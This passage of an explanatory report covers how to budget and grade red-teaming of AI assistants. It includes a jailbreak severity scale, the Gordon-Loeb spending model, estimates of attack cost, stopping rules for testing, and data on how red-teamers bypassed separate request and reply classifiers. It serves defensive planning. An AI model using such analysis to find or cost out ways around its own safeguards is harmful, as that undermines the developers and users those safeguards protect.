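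These results are a good reason to test more ordinary harms, but not to stop testing for weapons. The conversations mostly show what curious, everyday chatbot users ask for, and a lone actor who appears once in ten million conversations would hardly affect the average. Five-point scales also understate differences in severity. Suppose a weapon would do $10 billion of damage, and one in a million users who get the answer would build it. The expected harm is $10,000 per answer. If a fraud costs $5,000 and one in ten users who get the answer would commit it, the expected harm is $500 per answer. The weapon answer is 20 times as harmful, but if the model gives 100 times as many fraud answers, fraud does five times as much harm in total. A developer therefore needs to estimate the number of requests as well as the harm from each.

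### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks combines several of these considerations. Anthropic published the draft after it redeployed Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, both this scale and the Frontier Model Forum's later rating system are modelled on the standard scoring system for software flaws.

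Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a level:

| Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools don't allow |
| Breadth | The same jailbreak works on many kinds of task |
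| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever its other scores are. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

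Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer should regrade its known jailbreaks as rival models improve, and may find that some no longer need urgent repair.

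The scale also separates skill in hacking from skill in jailbreaking. An attacker model that handles the persuasion makes a jailbreak easier to use, which raises the jailbreak's weaponization score but not its capability gain score. The capability gain score is highest when the output helps experts and lower when it helps only novices. That seems reasonable for cyberattacks, where skilled attackers are common and can do great damage. It would suit biological weapons poorly if the main worry is the lone actor, because help that is useless to an expert could be what a novice lacks.

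## How much to spend and on what

A developer that has chosen its attackers and graded its known flaws still has to set a total budget. The usual starting point is a computer security model of how much a firm should spend to protect information, such as a customer list, when each extra dollar of protection achieves less than the one before (Gordon and Loeb, 2002, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*).

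### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a firm spends z on security. An attack would succeed with probability v without that spending and with probability S(z) after it. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Somebody will always attack a public chatbot, so L here is simply the loss. The firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z)] × L − z.

The firm should keep spending for as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. To find that point it needs a curve for S(z), and one of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is

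S(z) = v/(αz + 1),

where α measures how much each dollar achieves. If α is one per million dollars, spending $1 million halves the chance of a breach and spending $2 million cuts it to a third. The best amount to spend is then

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

An assistant that handles customers' payments might have a 20% chance over a year of a breach that would cost $50 million, so the expected loss is $10 million. With α at one per million dollars, the best amount to spend is (√10 − 1) million dollars, or $2.16 million. Spending that much lowers the chance of a breach to 6.3% and the expected loss to $3.16 million.

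*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, analyzes spending in steps of $1 million. For the payments assistant, the first million saves $5 million, the second $1.67 million and the third only $0.83 million, so the firm should spend $2 million.

The best spend changes with each input:

| Change | Best spend | Chance of a breach afterwards | What the change could represent |
|---|---|---|---|
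| None | $2.16m | 6.3% | The example above |
| v doubles to 40% | $3.47m | 8.9% | Attackers get a more persuasive model |
| α halves | $2.47m | 8.9% | Testers mostly find copies of known flaws, or repairs are narrow |
| The developer bears a fifth of the loss | $0.41m | 14.1% | Most of the harm falls on strangers |

Doubling the vulnerability raises optimal spending by only 60%, because the extra money goes on less productive work. Halving α also raises it, since the firm has to spend more to reach a tolerable risk. But if α falls to a tenth of its original value, optimal spending is zero, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar.

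The last row of the table shows the size of the externality. A developer that bears a fifth of the loss stops spending at $0.41 million and leaves society with an expected loss of $7.1 million, more than twice what it would be if the developer bore all of the loss.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of curves, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The curve used above belongs to the first family, and its ceiling is 25%. The $2.16 million in the example is 22% of the expected loss.

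The ceiling has become a rule of thumb. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents, advising a budget of no more than a third of the expected harm and describing anything above that as over-insurance.

The ceiling doesn't hold for every curve. Gordon and Loeb left that question open, and Willemson settled it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* by building curves that meet all of their conditions and have a best spend of nearly 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. This happens when money can remove a threat completely. If $9 million would eliminate an expected loss of $10 million, and half the money would eliminate only half the loss, the firm should spend the whole $9 million.

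The proof also assumes that the firm already has some security in place and pays no start-up cost. If a developer had to spend $500,000 on tools and staff before its first test, the share in the example would rise by 5 percentage points.

In the second family of curves, S(z) = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With the same L and α as before, the best amount to spend is $1.73 million if v is 20%, $14.8 million if v is 90%, and nothing if v is 98%. An open-weight model is probably close to the last case when the attacker knows how to remove its safeguards.

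### Catastrophic harm

Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't intended for catastrophic losses. In the model, a certain loss of $10 million is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion. Few people would agree if the larger loss would bankrupt the firm or kill thousands of people.

The model also needs values for L and α, which nobody knows for events that have never happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The best spend from the formula above is then:

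| Spending that would halve the risk | Best spend if the loss is $10 billion | Best spend if the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.2 million | $31 million |
| $10 million | Nothing | $90 million |
| $100 million | Nothing | $216 million |

Reasonable people could defend any cell in this table, so the formula can't determine the budget, but it can show what they disagree about. For example, someone who wants to spend nothing has to argue that the loss would be fairly small and that testing achieves little.

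The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, found similar sensitivity at the scale of a whole economy. His model weighs the cost of reducing the risk against the value of the lives at stake, at $10 million per American. If the chance of extinction is 1% and spending could remove half of that risk, the best spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If the chance is 0.5% instead, the best spend falls to 8.3%. The average across many combinations of assumptions was over 8%, but the best spend was zero in some cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

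These figures cover society's spending on every way of reducing the risk, so they don't translate into a red-teaming budget for one company. They do suggest that the 37% ceiling is a poor reason to cap spending on catastrophic risks. For such risks, it makes more sense to choose a level of protection first and then find the cheapest way to reach it.

### Rules based on the attacker or a fixed standard

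One way to set that level is to spend until an attack costs more than the chosen attacker can pay. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, adds that an attack should ideally cost well over what the attacker would gain.

Testers can measure progress towards this goal with "Budget@90%", which Feng and colleagues propose reporting. It is the predicted number of tries per request that an attacker needs to break 90% of harmful requests. Multiplying it by the price of a try gives a cost to compare with what the attacker can spend. In the case described earlier, where breaking 95% of requests took a predicted 466 tries per request, breaking them would cost about $10 per request at 2.2 cents a try, which even a curious user with $50 could afford.

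Attackers who want money may give up before they run out of it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when. In their model, attacker and defender race to find the same flaw. If the attacker wins, they profit until the defender repairs it. Attacking stops being worthwhile when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's income × search productivity ÷ cost of effort.

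Suppose a working attack earns $20,000 a week, and each $1,000 of effort raises the attacker's discovery rate by 0.1 a week. The right-hand side is then 20,000 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 2. A defender who takes an average of one week to find the flaw and half a week to repair it has weekly rates of 1 and 2, which are just enough to deter the attack. If automation makes the attacker's effort 13 times cheaper, the right-hand side rises to 26, and the defender must be about 3.6 times as fast at both finding and repairing flaws.

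But deterrence can cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the defender's best choice is to pay for faster discovery and repair but still accept a one-in-three chance of compromise, down from one in two. This reduces the expected time the system spends compromised by 59%. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from real attacks. The model also fits fraud better than weapons, since someone who needs only a few answers to build a weapon gains little from keeping an attack usable for weeks.

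A fixed minimum standard requires the fewest guesses. A developer that fails Timm and colleagues' standard is missing defences that its competitors already use, but passing doesn't establish that a model is secure. Checking a model against a list of known attacks can cost a few thousand dollars, which even a small company can afford. However, the list goes out of date, and a company has no reason to do more once it passes.

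The three rules suit different harms. A minimum standard is a sensible baseline for everyone. Above it, the Gordon–Loeb calculation works reasonably well for fraud and other losses that a company can estimate from experience. For weapons, the attacker's means are a better guide because a developer can estimate them with less guesswork than the size of a catastrophe.

### An illustrative budget

This budget covers the payments assistant's first year. The quantities are assumptions, chosen to fit within the $2.16 million calculated above. The company rents its model at Claude Fable 5's launch prices and pays experts and engineers $200 an hour.

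| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 200 hours × $200 | $40,000 |
| Automated attacks | 400 harmful goals × 250 conversations × $0.98 | $98,000 |
| Judging | Model judges, then 100 hours of human review | $26,750 |
| Expert attacks | 1,000 hours × $200 | $200,000 |
| Bounty reserve | 4 rewards × $35,000, plus 400 reports × $50 to review | $160,000 |
| Repair | 15 causes × 160 hours × $200 | $480,000 |
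| Retesting | 4 rounds × about $51,200 | $204,750 |
| Monitoring after release | 2 analysts × $150,000, plus $20,000 for filters | $320,000 |
| **Subtotal** | | **$1,529,500** |
| Reserve for one major change | A new attack round, plus half the repair cost | $564,750 |
| **Total** | | **$2,094,250** |

Each automated conversation costs 49 cents for the target and an assumed 49 cents for the attacker. A model judge reads all 100,000 conversations at 6 cents each, for $6,000, and flags 2,500 of them. Five more judges reread those for $750, and people check the remaining 600 at ten minutes each, for $20,000. Each round of retesting repeats a quarter of the automated attacks and judging and adds 100 expert hours.

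Finding flaws takes about a third of the subtotal, and repair and retesting take 45%. Running the automated attacks and the first judge costs $104,000, or 7%. If token prices fell 13-fold, the company would save $96,000 of this, only about 6% of the subtotal. An attacker who relies on automation and doesn't have to replace banned accounts would save a far larger share of their costs.

The company can spend less on attacks by checking what the assistant can do. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated tester that sends at most one light probe when the target lacks the relevant ability. Otherwise, it starts with simple attacks and moves to more elaborate ones only after a refusal. If 100 of the 400 goals depended on a tool the assistant lacks, sending one conversation per goal instead of 250 would save about $24,400.

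The same tester also stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one example. This works well for a quick overview, but stopping there doesn't show how often the flaw appears or whether it has several causes. A company that plans to repair flaws should spend some of the savings on finding out.

Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise matching tests to a model's abilities. A small model that can't understand an encoded message doesn't need much testing with encoded attacks. They also recommend starting from the possible harm. A model used to summarise patient records deserves much more testing than the same model used for creative writing.

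Repair needs its own budget line because the people who find flaws often don't fix them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. If the payments company funded only the first five lines of the table, it would spend $524,750 on finding problems and have nothing budgeted for fixing them.

The total is only as good as the guess for α, so the company should revise it after the first round. For the curve used here,

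α = (v/S − 1)/z.

If the first $1 million lowers the estimated chance of a breach from 20% to 12%, α is 0.67 and the best total spend rises to $2.37 million. If the chance falls only to 19%, α is 0.05 and the best spend under the formula is zero. The company should then change its methods before spending more. The estimate of S is uncertain because it comes partly from tests that can miss the same flaws twice.

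### When to stop

Another block of testing is worth buying if

expected serious flaws × (loss avoided per flaw − repair cost per flaw) > cost of the block.

Suppose a block of testing is 100 expert hours and costs $20,000. Suppose also that the worst flaws have already been fixed, and that each remaining serious flaw adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $50 million breach. Fixing one of these flaws costs $32,000 and avoids an expected loss of $100,000, for a net gain of $68,000. The block is worth buying if the testers expect to find at least 0.29 serious flaws in it, or about one for every 340 hours.

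The testers can't know that rate in advance, but the time they have gone without finding a flaw gives them some evidence about it. If the true rate were twice the break-even rate, they would find nothing in four consecutive blocks only about 10% of the time. At exactly the break-even rate, they would find nothing 31% of the time, but stopping then costs the company nothing on average. Four empty blocks are therefore a reasonable signal to stop when the possible loss is of this kind. Where a missed flaw could kill people, the company should require more empty blocks before stopping.

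For the payments assistant, a complete stopping rule could require all of the following:

1. No serious flaw remains unrepaired.
2. Every repaired flaw has passed enough retests. An attack that used to work 20% of the time needs 14 failures in a row, which would happen only 4% of the time if the repair had done nothing.
3. The last four blocks found no serious flaw, and they included both human and automated attacks of more than one kind.
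4. The cheapest known attack costs more than the chosen attacker can pay.

The company should write this rule down before testing starts. If the budget runs out before the rule is met, the company can find more money, release the assistant without its riskiest tools, or delay the release.

### Why testing starts again

A stopping rule ends the testing of one version against the attacks known at the time. Some changes should reopen it:

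| Event | What has changed | What to run | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Both abilities and weaknesses | A full attack round | $324,750 |
| New tool or source of data | The harm an attacker can do | 50 hours of threat modelling, 40 new goals and 200 expert hours | $60,400 plus review |
| New public attack | Others can copy it without paying to develop it | 25 conversations for each of the 400 goals | $10,400 plus review |
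| Cheaper or better attacker model | The cost of every automated attack | The automated attacks and judging | $124,750 |

New models and tools arrive on a known date, but the models attackers use get cheaper gradually, so the company needs to set its own date for retesting against cheaper attacks. Suppose the cheapest known attack costs $5,000 and the chosen attacker has $1,000. If attack costs fell 13-fold a year, the average rate that Roodman and Bye estimate for benchmark performance, the attacker could afford it in about seven and a half months. Costs probably fall more slowly for the newest targets, so this is a cautious deadline.

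By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and one of its eight main lessons was that the work of securing AI systems is never complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. Testers attack and engineers repair, repeatedly, until the system resists a wide range of attacks. Because a repair may introduce a new risk, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders working together continuously may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of testing.

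Some reopened tests should look beyond the model. In one Microsoft case, an AI application for processing video used an outdated software component that a malicious file could have exploited to reach internal systems. The team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Tests that only sent harmful requests to the language model would have missed the flaw.

According to Majumdar and Chavan, repeated testing would eventually resolve every attack on a fixed list if each unresolved attack keeps some chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, about 990 rounds would be enough to resolve them all with 95% confidence.

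The list keeps changing, though, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Developers eventually fix each one, but there may always be others that nobody has found yet. If so, a developer can only try to find new attacks faster than its attackers do.

A developer can at least make sure that earlier fixes keep working. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every update must block, along with harmless requests that it must allow. The harmless requests prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. Running these tests is cheap compared with expert time. Running 600 old attacks 14 times each would cost the payments company about $8,700, at $1.04 per conversation including the judge.

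### Testing or defence

The company could also spend its next dollar on stronger safeguards. *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, an essay on ordinary computer security, argues that regular testing is neither essential nor a waste of money. Testing is worth the money when it leads to a repair or shows which defence to buy.

As with Anderson's bugs, the number of tests needed depends heavily on how many flaws each repair closes. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each test hits one at random. If each repair closes one flaw, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 7,500 tests to close them all. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the average is about 29. Finding a broad repair can therefore save far more on testing than it costs.

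Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented example of this trade-off. Anthropic reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Red-teamers then found attacks that got through because separate filters judged the request and the reply. Anthropic replaced those filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together, which worked better but used 50% more computation.

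*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this design with two later ones. A serious flaw here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the older filters | Serious flaws found | Red-team attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
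| Two-stage design | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final design | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

In the two-stage design, a small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because flagged conversations are checked again rather than refused. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Together, the safeguards add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

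The evidence that the final design is safer is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. At the older filters' rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

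The payments company can use these figures to compare spending on testing with spending on defence. Suppose it spends $2 million a year on running its model. The older filters would add $474,000 and the exchange classifier $711,000. The $237,000 difference would buy 1,185 hours of expert testing. If the exchange classifier halved the remaining 6.3% chance of a $50 million breach, it would cut the expected loss by about $1.6 million, well above its extra cost. The final design would cost only $20,000, so the company could easily afford both that defence and expert testing.

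The result depends on the size of the service, because filters cost more as traffic grows, while a round of testing costs about the same at any size. If the company spent $200 million a year on running its model and faced the same $50 million loss, the exchange classifier would cost $23.7 million more than the older filters and save the same $1.6 million. At that scale, testing and research into more efficient filters are both relatively cheap. But a company that rents its model usually can't build the probe itself, because it has no access to the model's internal calculations.

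Spending more on a defence doesn't always improve it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on hacking tasks and on investigating security incidents. The agents solved more hacking tasks as their budgets rose. In the investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score, while GPT-5.5 cost almost twice as much and scored lower. A company that uses AI agents to monitor its assistant should therefore compare several models before paying for longer investigations.
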